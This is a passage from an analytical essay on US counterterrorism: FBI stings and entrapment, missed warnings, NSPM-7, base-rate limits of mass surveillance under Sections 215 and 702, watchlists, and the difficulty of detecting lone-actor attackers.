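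The drawback is that nobody can know what the suspect would have done without the FBI's help. Some of that help has been extensive. Frontline cites a Harper's report that the FBI told informants in Chicago to pay a suspect so he could quit his job and concentrate on jihad.

In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015), Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk tried to measure how often stings create the crimes they stop. They collected 580 terrorism prosecutions since the September 2001 attacks and found that 317 (55 per cent) involved an informant. They checked those 317 for 20 indicators of possible entrapment, which were widespread and significantly more numerous in cases with a specific plot to attack. They estimated that only about 9 per cent of all jihadist prosecutions, and 5 per cent of those with informants, probably stopped a genuine threat.

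The indicators don't prove entrapment, because they include allegations as well as established facts. The 5 per cent figure is weaker still, since it depends on judging what each defendant would have done if the FBI had left him alone. The indicators are linked to specific plots because a sting is designed to turn vague intentions into a specific plot. As a result, the cases that look most like prevented attacks are often those in which the FBI played the largest part.

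In American federal courts, if government agents induced a crime, the prosecution must prove that the defendant was predisposed to commit it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) that this predisposition must have existed before the government first approached the defendant. In 2013 a federal appeals court applied the test to James Cromitie, who had planned with three other men from Newburgh, New York, to bomb synagogues and shoot down military aircraft. An informant had offered him as much as $250,000. The court rejected his entrapment defence by two votes to one.

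The government responds to critics that a sting tests an intention the suspect already has. In a December 2010 speech, Attorney General Eric Holder defended stings as an essential tool and said that people who called a recent case entrapment had misunderstood the facts or the law. Supporters add that a suspect can usually back out, and that a suspect the FBI ignores might find a real bomb-maker.

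That argument is convincing for a suspect who was already looking for weapons or accomplices, but much weaker for someone with violent opinions and no money, skill or contacts. Such a person may count as predisposed under the law yet be incapable of carrying out an attack. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk therefore proposed that agents should need reasonable suspicion before inducing anyone to commit a crime. They also wanted the entrapment defence to depend on whether the defendant was realistically likely to offend without the government's prompting.

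The same uncertainty makes it hard to count the FBI's successes. The bureau reported 440 terrorism "disruptions" in the 2015 financial year, up from 214 the year before and well above its target of 125. The Intercept's *FBI Won't Explain Its Bizarre New Way of Measuring Its Success* (2016) found that the total did not match the number of people arrested or charged. The FBI also said that between 2015 and 2018 it arrested 65 people who intended to attack the United States and had identified at least a general method or target. Its examples of disrupted plots from those years include those of Alexander Ciccolo, who planned to bomb a crowded place and received 20 years in prison, and Derrick Thompson, who received one year.

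### Attackers the FBI had already looked at

Some people have carried out attacks after the FBI looked into them and closed the file. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2020) found at least six such attacks.

| Attack | FBI inquiry | From closure to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood army base, November 2009 (13 killed) | January to June 2009 | Under 5 months |
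| Boston Marathon, April 2013 (3 killed by the bombs) | March to June 2011 | 22 months |
| Pulse nightclub, Orlando, June 2016 (49 killed) | May 2013 to March 2014 | 27 months |

Nidal Hasan, the Fort Hood gunman, was an army psychiatrist who had been writing to Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical cleric in Yemen. An independent commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, found that weaknesses in the FBI's procedures contributed to delays and possible missed chances to stop him. It recommended formal deadlines for routine assessments and more training for the task force officers who carry them out.

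In Boston, the agent who assessed Tamerlan Tsarnaev did not search some available databases, interview his wife or former girlfriend, or ask about any plans to travel to Russia. The Inspector General could not say whether these steps would have revealed anything. The agent set up a border alert, but the FBI took no action when Tsarnaev later went to Russia. The agent may not have received the alert, and said he would not have acted on it because he had closed the assessment. His supervisors thought the trip deserved further investigation.

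The Orlando attack is harder to blame on carelessness. The FBI had opened an investigation of Omar Mateen, so agents had more than the limited powers of an assessment. They interviewed him twice and sent informants to talk to him over ten months, then concluded that the original allegations were unfounded. A more thorough inquiry would not have found a plan if he had none at the time.

The FBI's attempts to fix the problem were incomplete. In 2015 it required agents to interview the subjects of terrorism assessments and search certain databases, but later reviews found that field offices had not always complied. In 2017 it re-examined the terrorism assessments it had closed over the previous three years and judged that 6 per cent needed more work. Field offices left nearly 40 per cent of those untouched for 18 months, until the Inspector General asked about them. When the FBI looked again,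 it decided that two-thirds of these needed more investigation, and some led to full investigations.

Even that review probably missed cases. Headquarters staff were supposed to check a sample of the field offices' decisions, but could choose which ones. One staff member said he had picked "easy" and "less complex" assessments.

The FBI also found that constant hoaxes, malicious accusations and reports about people with mental illness had desensitised its agents to real threats. Encouraging the public to report more could therefore make agents less likely to notice an important tip.

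Checking people again after closing their files would address cases like Mateen's. The New York and Chicago offices searched databases again for everyone they had assessed, and New York reopened a small percentage of its cases because of new information. The FBI's lawyers objected that closing an adequate assessment ended the authority for further searches. Repeated checks would also keep many innocent people under suspicion indefinitely, since few people on file are plotters. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General asked the FBI to decide whether all offices should make such checks, and reported that the recommendation was still open in August 2025.

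### Domestic terrorism and NSPM-7

The FBI's priorities changed again in 2025. Newsday reported that the bureau's new list put "Crush Violent Crime" alongside "Defend the Homeland" at the top, whereas Mueller had put violent crime near the bottom. The administration also assigned FBI agents to help with immigration enforcement.

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed NSPM-7, a national security memorandum titled *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025). It puts the Joint Terrorism Task Forces in charge of a national strategy to stop political violence before it happens. The task forces are to investigate people who recruit others for violence, as well as the funders and staff of organisations that aid such crimes. The memorandum attributes the violence to movements that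 call themselves anti-fascist and lists "common threads" among them, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender".

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the memorandum creates no new legal powers. Even Jindia and Benavidez (2026) accept this in *Enemies of the State*, a highly critical report for the campaign group Free Press. But FBI agents already need so little evidence to open an assessment that a president can change whom they look at without changing the law.

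The FBI has since set up an NSPM-7 Joint Mission Center. Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* reports that the tax authorities lent the center ten agents and three analysts. The Justice Department created a separate unit, Joint Task Force Vanguard, to carry out NSPM-7. *How a little-known Trump directive reshaped the government's counterterrorism approach* (Haas, 2026) describes NSPM-7 as the framework for a series of investigations and prosecutions.

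The administration's memorandum cites Kirk's murder, two attempts to assassinate Trump, the killing of a healthcare executive and a shooting at an immigration office in Dallas. The administration argues that organised campaigns lie behind such attacks, so investigators must pursue the networks and their money as well as the gunmen. The memorandum refers to criminal conduct and requires agencies to follow the law, and the Justice Department has strongly denied that its work under the memorandum infringes free speech.

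Critics reply that the policy treats lawful opinions as signs of terrorism. Jindia and Benavidez say the Department of Homeland Security has investigated people for protesting, handing out leaflets about legal rights and texting about the location of immigration officers. Talking Points Memo reports that the department's agents cited the memorandum when they went undercover to watch unions and churches in Minneapolis. Its *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump's NSPM-7* (2026) reports criticism from more than one side of politics.

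The memorandum gives little evidence for its central claim about organised campaigns. In most of the shootings and assassination attempts it cites, the authorities have named only one suspect. The views it lists as common threads are also a poor guide to who is dangerous, because millions of peaceful people hold at least one of them.

The ban on assessments based solely on free speech offers some protection, but it depends heavily on FBI agents' own compliance. GAO found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules on assessments, which the FBI accepts probably undercounts them. Agents can also obey the ban and still investigate too readily. When the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed earlier FBI investigations connected with the animal rights group PETA, it did not find that agents had targeted anyone solely for their speech, but it questioned whether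 they had enough facts to open several of the cases as full investigations.

A new national counterterrorism strategy in May 2026 promised to "map" violent left-wing and anti-fascist groups, identify their members and disrupt them before they act. It also said the government would not "weaponize" counterterrorism powers against Americans. Arnold & Porter's *America First Counterterrorism* (2026) warned that the plan might face legal challenges, because courts have limited the domestic use of national security powers when it affects freedom of speech and association.

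## Mass surveillance, watchlists and civil liberties

An FBI inquiry usually starts with a tip about a particular person, but surveillance can produce leads that no member of the public would report. Investigators can trace the people a known suspect phones, emails or pays. They can also search a whole population's records for anyone who behaves like a plotter. Such a search could in principle uncover attackers with no link to a known suspect, but in practice it mostly finds innocent people.

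### Why searching everyone produces false alarms

Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 3,000 plotters, and a computer program flags 99 per cent of the plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 2,970 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about 1 per cent of the people it flags are plotters.

The program correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people, but it still flags far more of them than plotters. This is because the base rate, the share of plotters in the population, is very low, with almost 100,000 innocent people for every plotter.

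Starting from a lead raises the base rate. Suppose investigators apply the same program only to 10,000 people who have been in contact with known terrorists, and 100 of those people are plotters.

| Group searched | Plotters in the group | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 3,000 | 2,970 | 299,997 | 1% |
| 10,000 contacts of known terrorists | 100 | 99 | 10 | 91% |

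The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before it × (chance of flagging a plotter ÷ chance of flagging an innocent person)

The term in brackets is 990 in both searches. For someone picked from the whole population, the chance of being a plotter rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. For a contact of a known terrorist, it rises from 1 in 100 to about 10 in 11. But agents who follow only such leads never look at the other 2,900 plotters.

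The example makes the program look better than a real one would be. Plotters are so few and so varied that nobody has enough cases to build a test this accurate. If a program caught half the plotters and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, about one in 2,000 of the people it flagged would be a plotter. The example also assumes 3,000 plotters, far more than the few dozen cases Mueller and Stewart counted in the United States over twelve years.

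Supporters of such searches can reply that a flag need only lead to a second check. If that check were as accurate as the program and independent of it, 2,940 plotters and 300 innocent people would remain flagged, so about 91 per cent of the flags would again be correct. But checks are seldom independent. A journalist who phones militants, for example, will look suspicious in both call and travel records. Checking 303,000 people would also take nearly 17 years at the FBI's recent rate of about 18,000 assessments a year.

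### Telephone records under Section 215

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to use this power to collect the records of most telephone calls in the United States. The records included the numbers, date and length of each call, but not what was said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

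The NSA collected everyone's phone records but did not search them all for suspicious patterns. An analyst needed reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, and could then see its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number has 100 contacts and none overlap, one such search covers more than a million numbers. An analyst can learn almost nothing about a person from such a distant link to the original suspect.

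After the leak, officials defended this programme together with Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad. New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014) quotes President Obama as saying that the information had averted at least 50 threats. The intelligence agencies listed 54 cases.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the claim using classified files. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), its chairman's statement to Congress, describes the Board as an independent executive-branch agency that weighs counterterrorism against civil liberties. The Board found that only 12 of the 54 cases involved Section 215. It sorted them by what the telephone records had contributed, and counted some cases more than once.

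| Contribution of the telephone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helping to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealing that a known suspect was in the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

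The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, an Islamist group in Somalia. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI had investigated him before. New America noted that the bureau waited two months after the NSA's tip before monitoring his calls, although officials had defended the programme for its speed. In most of the other cases, the records repeated what the FBI had learned by other means.

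Officials also argued that the programme might have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, the September 11 hijacker who called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where he was. The Board replied that the agency already had the safe house's number and could have asked telephone companies for records of calls to that number alone. It blamed the failure to find him mainly on agencies not sharing information.

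Defenders also compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if no burglar has come. That is a fair point about rare events, but the programme gave no warning of attempts that did occur, such as the 2009 plot against the New York subway, the underwear bomb that December and the car bomb in Times Square in 2010. A majority of the Board recommended ending the programme. In 2015 Congress stopped the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies.

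### Foreign targets and the subway plot

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Collection starts from a particular person's telephone number or email address. The FISA court approves the agencies' procedures once a year but does not approve each target, and targets need not be suspected terrorists. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

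Its best-known success began on 6 September 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States emailed him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and began watching his home on 7 September. Two days later he set off for New York to bomb the subway.

The emails exposed the plot, and agents followed Zazi, but the authorities blundered by alerting him. Police stopped his car on a bridge into the city, and an imam whom investigators had questioned told him of their interest. He therefore gave up the plan and flew home, and the FBI arrested him on 19 September. The bulk telephone records later supplied a number for one accomplice, whom the FBI already knew about.

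The Board reported on Section 702 in July 2014 and judged it much more valuable than the telephone programme. The Board found about 30 cases in which the surveillance had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot, and about 20 in which it had helped an existing investigation. Most of these cases involved only foreign countries.

The subway plot shows the value of watching a known terrorist's email. It is weaker evidence that the government needed Section 702 to do so. An ordinary FISA order requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and the government could probably have met that test for an al-Qaeda courier. Section 702 matters more when an agency has many targets or less evidence about each one.

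The programme also collects messages between Americans and its targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. In an opinion published in 2023, a FISA court judge described improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd. Also in 2023, a majority of the Board asked Congress to require court approval for searches aimed at Americans.

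### How 225 terrorism cases began

New America examined what started the investigations of 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since September 2001, or who died before it could charge them. Most began with informants, tips from the community or targeted intelligence operations. Section 215 played a part in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the investigations, Section 702 in 4.4 per cent and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority in 1.3 per cent.

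For 62 people, or 28 per cent, the public record did not show how the case began. If NSA surveillance had started all of those investigations, its share would rise from 7.5 to about 35 per cent. This is very unlikely, since informants took part in 23 of them, but it shows how much secrecy could distort the result.

Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, called the study fatally flawed. He argued that the NSA looks for foreigners abroad, so its successes may never lead to an American prosecution, and that when they do, prosecutors usually present evidence gathered by the FBI. He added that information can matter long after a case opens. After the Boston bombing, for example, telephone records could have helped show whether the attackers had foreign accomplices. He also noted that 24 of the 105 incidents took place before Section 215 collection began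 in its later form.

His objections are a strong argument against using the study to judge Section 702, whose successes the Board found were mainly abroad. They are a much weaker defence of Section 215, which was meant to find connections inside the United States. The Board also saw the classified files and counted help at every stage of an investigation, but still found little benefit from Section 215.

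### Watchlists and the no-fly list

Watchlists let governments restrict people on suspicion, without a trial. The FBI-run Terrorist Screening Center, created in 2003, keeps the main American list, and agencies can add anyone they reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism. According to government court filings, the list included about 1.2 million people in 2017, of whom roughly 4,600 were American citizens or permanent residents. Most people on it face extra questions and searches when they travel. A smaller group, about 81,000 people in 2016, cannot fly to, from or within the United States.

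Watchlists work best when agencies already have a suspect. In May 2010 customs officers removed Faisal Shahzad from a flight to Dubai two days after he tried to bomb Times Square, because the FBI had identified him and put him on the no-fly list. The list failed in December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned American diplomats about him, but officials had not moved his name from a larger intelligence database to the watchlist. The no-fly list then had fewer than 4,000 names. Officials loosened the criteria after the attack, which reduced the risk of missing someone but increased the risk of listing the wrong people.

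Some watchlist errors are cases of mistaken identity. In 2004 airline staff repeatedly stopped Senator Edward Kennedy because his name resembled an alias on a list. In other cases the listing itself is wrong. That same year an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued a year later, but a judge did not order the government to correct its records until 2014.

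Travellers can complain to a redress office at the Department of Homeland Security. The department has said that about 98 per cent of applicants have no connection with the watchlist, as the base rates would lead one to expect when officials match common names against a long list. For years the office would not say whether a person was listed. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this denied people on the no-fly list a fair hearing. The government now tells Americans whether they are on that list and sometimes summarises the reasons, but it can withhold classified evidence.

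In 2024, the Supreme Court slightly strengthened the position of people who sue over their placement on the no-fly list. The government had removed Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, from the list and argued that this ended his lawsuit. The justices unanimously disagreed, because officials had not shown that they would never put him back for the same reasons.

### Must people give up liberty to be safer?

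Posner and Vermeule made the fullest case for the trade in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). Their argument has four main steps:

1. If a government already uses its security measures efficiently, it can provide more security only by reducing liberty.
2. When the threat grows, extra security is worth more, so the best balance moves away from liberty.
3. Officials judge that balance about as well in an emergency as at other times.
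4. Judges know less and act more slowly, so in an emergency they should defer to officials.

The argument depends heavily on measures being efficient. If a measure does nothing for security, ending it gives people more liberty without making them less safe. The telephone programme came close to being such a measure. Airport body scanners are another example of inefficiency, because passengers gained privacy while the scanning continued. Early models showed screeners a detailed image of the naked body. Congress required software that shows a generic outline instead, and by mid-2013 the TSA had removed the machines that could not use it.

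Posner and Vermeule claim that officials do no worse in emergencies than at other times, not that they are never wrong. The telephone programme is a difficult case for both sides. Officials greatly overstated its results, which is a reason not to take their word about secret successes. But judges on the secret court had repeatedly approved it, and the body that exposed its weakness belonged to the executive branch. This supports independent review by people with access to classified files more than it supports trust in officials or reliance on courts.

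Waldron's *Security and Liberty* (2003) criticises the image of a balance between the two. One objection is that it hides how unequally liberty is lost. Most people give up little, while a minority who resemble the suspects lose a great deal, so the majority gains safety by reducing other people's liberty. The New York Police Department's Demographics Unit, for example, recorded where Muslims ate, shopped and prayed. The department's intelligence chief testified in 2012 that he knew of no lead from the unit's reports since he took over in 2006, and the department closed the unit in 2014. Posner and Vermeule reply that there is little evidence that governments treat minorities worse in emergencies than at other times. Even if that is true, it does not answer Waldron's objection that the loss of liberty is unfairly distributed.

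Waldron also warned that reducing liberty gives the state more power, which can itself be a danger. Later officials inherit that power and may use it against other targets, as the FBI's recent work on anti-fascist movements illustrates. Waldron wanted evidence that a measure would make people safer, since a frightened public may welcome restrictions simply because they show that the government is acting.

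Posner and Vermeule argue that governments can restore liberties after an emergency, and point out that the United States dropped most of its wartime restrictions after earlier wars. The record since 2001 is mixed. Congress ended bulk telephone collection, and Section 215's expanded powers and Section 702 have since lapsed, but those laws had expiry dates. The watchlists and the FBI's looser rules for opening inquiries have no expiry dates and are still in use.

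### Self-censorship and the costs of hardening

Surveillance can also affect people whom no agency investigates. After the Snowden leaks, the writers' association PEN America surveyed 520 American writers, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. The respondents belonged to a group that campaigns for free expression, so they may not be typical. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, measured behaviour instead and found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20 per cent after June 2013, when the leaks began. Some of the fall may reflect declining interest in the news, but Penney found no similar drop in other groups of articles.

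Hardening usually intrudes less on each person. A guard who searches every bag does not need to know the owner's name, religion or friends, and keeps no file afterwards. New York police began random bag searches on the subway in 2005, and a federal appeals court upheld them the next year. Passengers may refuse a search and leave. The burden also falls on voters in general, who can object. But these searches also have a low yield, and hardening can take public space away from everyone. The government closed Pennsylvania Avenue to cars outside the White House in 1995 and has never reopened it.

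Searches meant to protect places can also affect some groups more than others. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 let police search people in designated areas without suspecting them of anything. In the year to March 2010 police made about 101,000 of these searches, and none led to an arrest for a terrorism offence. Relative to population, they searched black and Asian people much more often than white people. The searches may have deterred someone, but no one has shown that they did. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in 2010, and Britain replaced it with a narrower one.

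### Section 702 and the Board in late 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. The court had approved the year's procedures on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, calculates that they remain valid until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the law, existing orders stay in force until they expire, and companies must still obey them. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

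Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure measures how much the intelligence is used, and it covers much more than terrorism. The programme's targets include spies, cartel leaders and hackers, according to a fact sheet from House Intelligence Committee Democrats. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a statement by President Trump crediting the programme with military success in Venezuela and Iran.

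In November supporters tried to revive the law through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that they hoped to revive it even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it without a proper debate, and asked that agencies be required to get a warrant before searching for Americans' communications. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the bill.

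The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Requiring a warrant to search for an American would not have kept the NSA from discovering the subway plot, because it found Zazi's emails by watching the courier. The requirement could slow agents looking for an American's earlier messages after a tip.

The Board cannot now repeat its earlier reviews with the same independence. James (2026) recounts in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that Trump fired two of its members without cause. The departures of January 2025 left only one of its five seats filled, too few for a quorum. In November 2026, James was still urging a court to protect the Board's independence.

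## Attackers who act alone

The NSA discovered the 2009 subway plot because Najibullah Zazi emailed an al-Qaeda courier the agency was already watching. Someone who plots alone has no reason to send such an email and leaves few of the other traces that lead investigators to a group.

Investigators usually start with one known member of a group and work outwards through his phone, email and bank records. Airline and border records show who went to the same meeting or training camp. Informants can join the group, and arrested members may name others. Each new name gives investigators more records to search, so one careless member can expose everyone.

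Most of these traces disappear when one person acts alone with everyday means. He has no accomplices to phone and none who could inform on him. A knife or a hired vehicle costs too little to need a backer, and an attack in his own city involves no suspicious travel. The remaining traces are what he searches for, buys and says to the people around him. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium gave themselves away by searching online for how to make explosives, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), but an attacker with a knife has much less to look up.

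### Who counts as a lone actor

A lone actor prepares and carries out an attack without direction or material help from a group. Direction means orders or instructions for the attack, and material help includes money, weapons and training. Propaganda that a group publishes for anyone to read is neither. Shamsud-Din Jabbar, who drove a truck into a New Year crowd in New Orleans in January 2025, declared his support for Islamic State, the jihadist group that once ruled parts of Iraq and Syria. He still counts as a lone actor because the FBI concluded that he had acted alone.

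Online coaching is harder to classify. An attacker is acting under direction if a member of a group picks his target or talks him through his preparations, even if the two never meet. If he only chats with people who share his views, he is still a lone actor. The difference matters to investigators because an intelligence agency may already be reading the coach's messages.

Three American supporters of Islamic State thought they were taking orders from its officials, but they were talking to undercover FBI agents. Although no terrorist group directed them, Rose and Morrison (2021) left them out of *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* because the men probably thought and behaved like people under command.

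Two people who plan together do not meet the definition, because they are a small group and either may give the other away. Many researchers still count pairs as lone actors. Rose and Morrison included pairs and trios with no ties to a larger group, while *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* requires a single attacker with no direct influence from like-minded people. Studies of "lone actors" therefore cover somewhat different populations.

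Being alone is also a matter of degree. In *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)*, McBride, Strayer and colleagues (2025) scored some 320 non-Islamists who committed attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. The score combined 20 signs of connection to other extremists, such as accomplices, training or radical friends. Most people scored between the two extremes and few scored zero, so the attackers did not divide clearly into loners and group members.

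### How much other people knew

Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone attacks, and found that others generally knew about their grievances or views. According to the figures quoted by Rose and Morrison, other people knew of the extremist ideology in 79 per cent of cases, family or friends knew of the intention to commit terrorism in 64 per cent, and someone knew details of the preparations in 58 per cent.

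The FBI's study, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* (2019), covered 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. HSToday reports that someone else knew of the planning or preparation in only a quarter of them. Gill and colleagues' higher figure may largely reflect their sample, which included people who never carried out an attack, since police are more likely to catch plotters who talk. The FBI's figure is probably the better guide to attackers whom police fail to stop.

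But few of the FBI's 52 were completely isolated. Most had relatives, acquaintances or online contacts who could notice troubling behaviour, and more than half of those bystanders tried to intervene or voiced concern, according to UPI (2019). They did not always tell the police. Police1's *IACP quick take commonalities of homeland attackers* describes 20 attackers in the United States, 18 of whom had shown signs that bystanders noticed. Community leaders and company employees report more readily than family and close friends, who see the most but often resist going to the police.

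Some attackers show little outward change. A European study by RUSI (2016), a London defence institute, found a change in behaviour in 34 per cent of lone attackers, and in only 15 per cent of those on the far right. Bystanders may also have less time now to notice. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) says radicalisation took an average of 18 months in 2005 and 13 months in 2016, and can now take weeks. Jabbar posted videos announcing his support for Islamic State only hours before he attacked.

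### Why the signs predict poorly

After an attack, investigators know whose messages to read and what to look for. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, reviewed the case of the man who killed 11 people in Pittsburgh in 2018 and found 72 per cent of the warning signs on an 18-item checklist for lone attackers. But studying one attacker cannot show how many harmless people would score as high.

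*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) measured how common such signs are by surveying 2,108 ordinary people in Britain, the United States and western Europe and comparing them with 125 lone attackers. Of the ordinary people, 22.6 per cent knew someone with an extremist ideology and 7.8 per cent had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. The attackers were more likely to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder or contact with extremists, but no single factor separated the two groups. The percentages are rough because the survey used an online panel that was not representative.

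Suppose that 10 of a country's 250 million adults will attack alone this year. Suppose also that, among the other adults, acquaintances notice extremist views in 2 per cent, and 1 in 10,000 tells someone of an intention to attack but never attacks. Finally, suppose that the attackers show each sign about as often as those in the 2014 study did.

| Sign | Attackers who show it | Other people who show it | Attackers among those who show it |
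|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist views | 8 | 5 million | 1 in 625,000 |
| A stated intention to attack | 6 | 25,000 | About 1 in 4,000 |

A stated intention is by far the better sign, but checking everyone who stated one would still take more assessments than the FBI opens in a year. A check may also find nothing, since the FBI has closed inquiries into people who later carried out attacks. Clemmow and colleagues think that scores based on such signs may be most useful for deciding which cases to examine first.

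The authorities can know a lot about a movement and still fail to identify its next attackers, as an attack in San Diego showed in May 2026. Two teenagers allegedly killed three people at a mosque. *At a Mosque in San Diego, Trump’s Counterterrorism Strategy Falls Flat* (Beck and Ware, 2026) reports that they livestreamed the attack and called themselves "Sons of Tarrant", after the man who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. They wore patches of Atomwaffen, a neo-Nazi group that federal prosecutors had spent years dismantling, and cited Terrorgram, an online network that the State Department had designated as terrorist in January 2025. Atomwaffen's symbols and ideas could still inspire strangers after arrests had broken up the group.

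Beck and Ware criticise the national counterterrorism strategy for not mentioning the far right. That omission could draw agents away from similar cases in future, but it is a weak explanation for this one, because the strategy was published only about two weeks before the attack.

### How often they attack and how many they kill

Lone actors carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in Western countries over the past five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. The institute also found them three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. That ratio may be too high, because a lone plotter who gives up often leaves no record, while a group's failed plot is more likely to end in court.

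Europol counted 22 completed attacks in the European Union in 2025, which killed six people. Lone actors carried out 12 of the attacks, nine of them with blades. Left-wing and anarchist attackers carried out 11, mainly against buildings and vehicles, and hurt nobody.

Deaths from terrorism in the West rose from 15 in 2024 to 57 in 2025. About half of the 57 died in two attacks. Jabbar killed 14 people in New Orleans, and a father and son killed 15 at a Jewish celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney in December. With totals this small, one or two attacks can create or erase a trend.

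Worldwide, organised groups kill far more people than lone attackers do. Four groups, including Islamic State and its affiliates, were responsible for 3,869 of the 5,582 terrorism deaths in 2025. No lone attacker has killed anywhere near as many people as died in the attacks of September 2001.

Estimates differ on whether lone or group attacks are deadlier on average. McBride and colleagues cite one estimate that a lone attack in the United States kills more than twice as many people as an attack by a member of an unknown group. Another study found 0.62 deaths per lone attack and 1.60 per group attack.

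In McBride and colleagues' data, the least connected quarter of attackers killed an average of 1.7 people each, and the most connected quarter killed 0.35. Part of this difference reflects the attackers' aims. Many of the best connected were environmental and animal rights extremists, whose attacks for those causes targeted places such as laboratories and killed nobody. The data also include the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, which killed 60 people and whose motive investigators never established. If that gunman is in the least connected quarter, removing him lowers its average from 1.7 to about 1. Among attacks that killed or injured someone, they found no significant difference in deaths. The case for worrying about lone attackers therefore rests more on how hard they are to stop than on how many people each one kills.

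### Protecting crowds

Of the 52 attackers the FBI studied, 79 per cent chose targets with little or no security. Crowds form in far more places than any city can protect. Suppose barriers cover 10 of a city's 100 busy streets and stop 80 per cent of the vehicle attacks there. If attackers choose streets at random, the barriers stop 8 per cent of all vehicle attacks. If half of all attacks are on those ten streets because the streets are famous, the barriers stop 40 per cent. If attackers switch to unprotected streets, the barriers stop none, though the crowds there may be smaller. Barriers are therefore most useful where large crowds gather predictably and the place itself attracts attackers.

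Bourbon Street in New Orleans is such a place. The city installed movable steel posts there in 2017, after vehicle attacks on crowds in Europe, but they became unreliable, partly because carnival beads jammed them. When Jabbar attacked, workers were replacing the posts in time for the Super Bowl that February. Another barrier was down, and a parked police car did not close the gap. Officials had chosen the right street years earlier, but failed to protect it adequately during the repairs. Finishing the work sooner might not have prevented the attack, because the new posts could stop only slow-moving vehicles. Police limited the harm by shooting Jabbar dead soon after he crashed, and the bombs he had left nearby did not explode.

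Major events are easier to protect than streets, because organisers know the date, control the entrances and can bring in extra police. A CTC Sentinel article (2026) on lessons from the 2024 Paris Olympics for the 2026 football World Cup credits the success of the Games to intelligence work, cooperation between agencies, defences against drones and visible security. All were in place at once, so the outcome cannot show which mattered most.

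Event security also leaves crowds outside the perimeter exposed. New Orleans was due to host a major college football game later on the day of Jabbar's attack, but he struck people in the street. Nobody has shown that stadium security influenced his choice.

### Limiting weapons and ingredients

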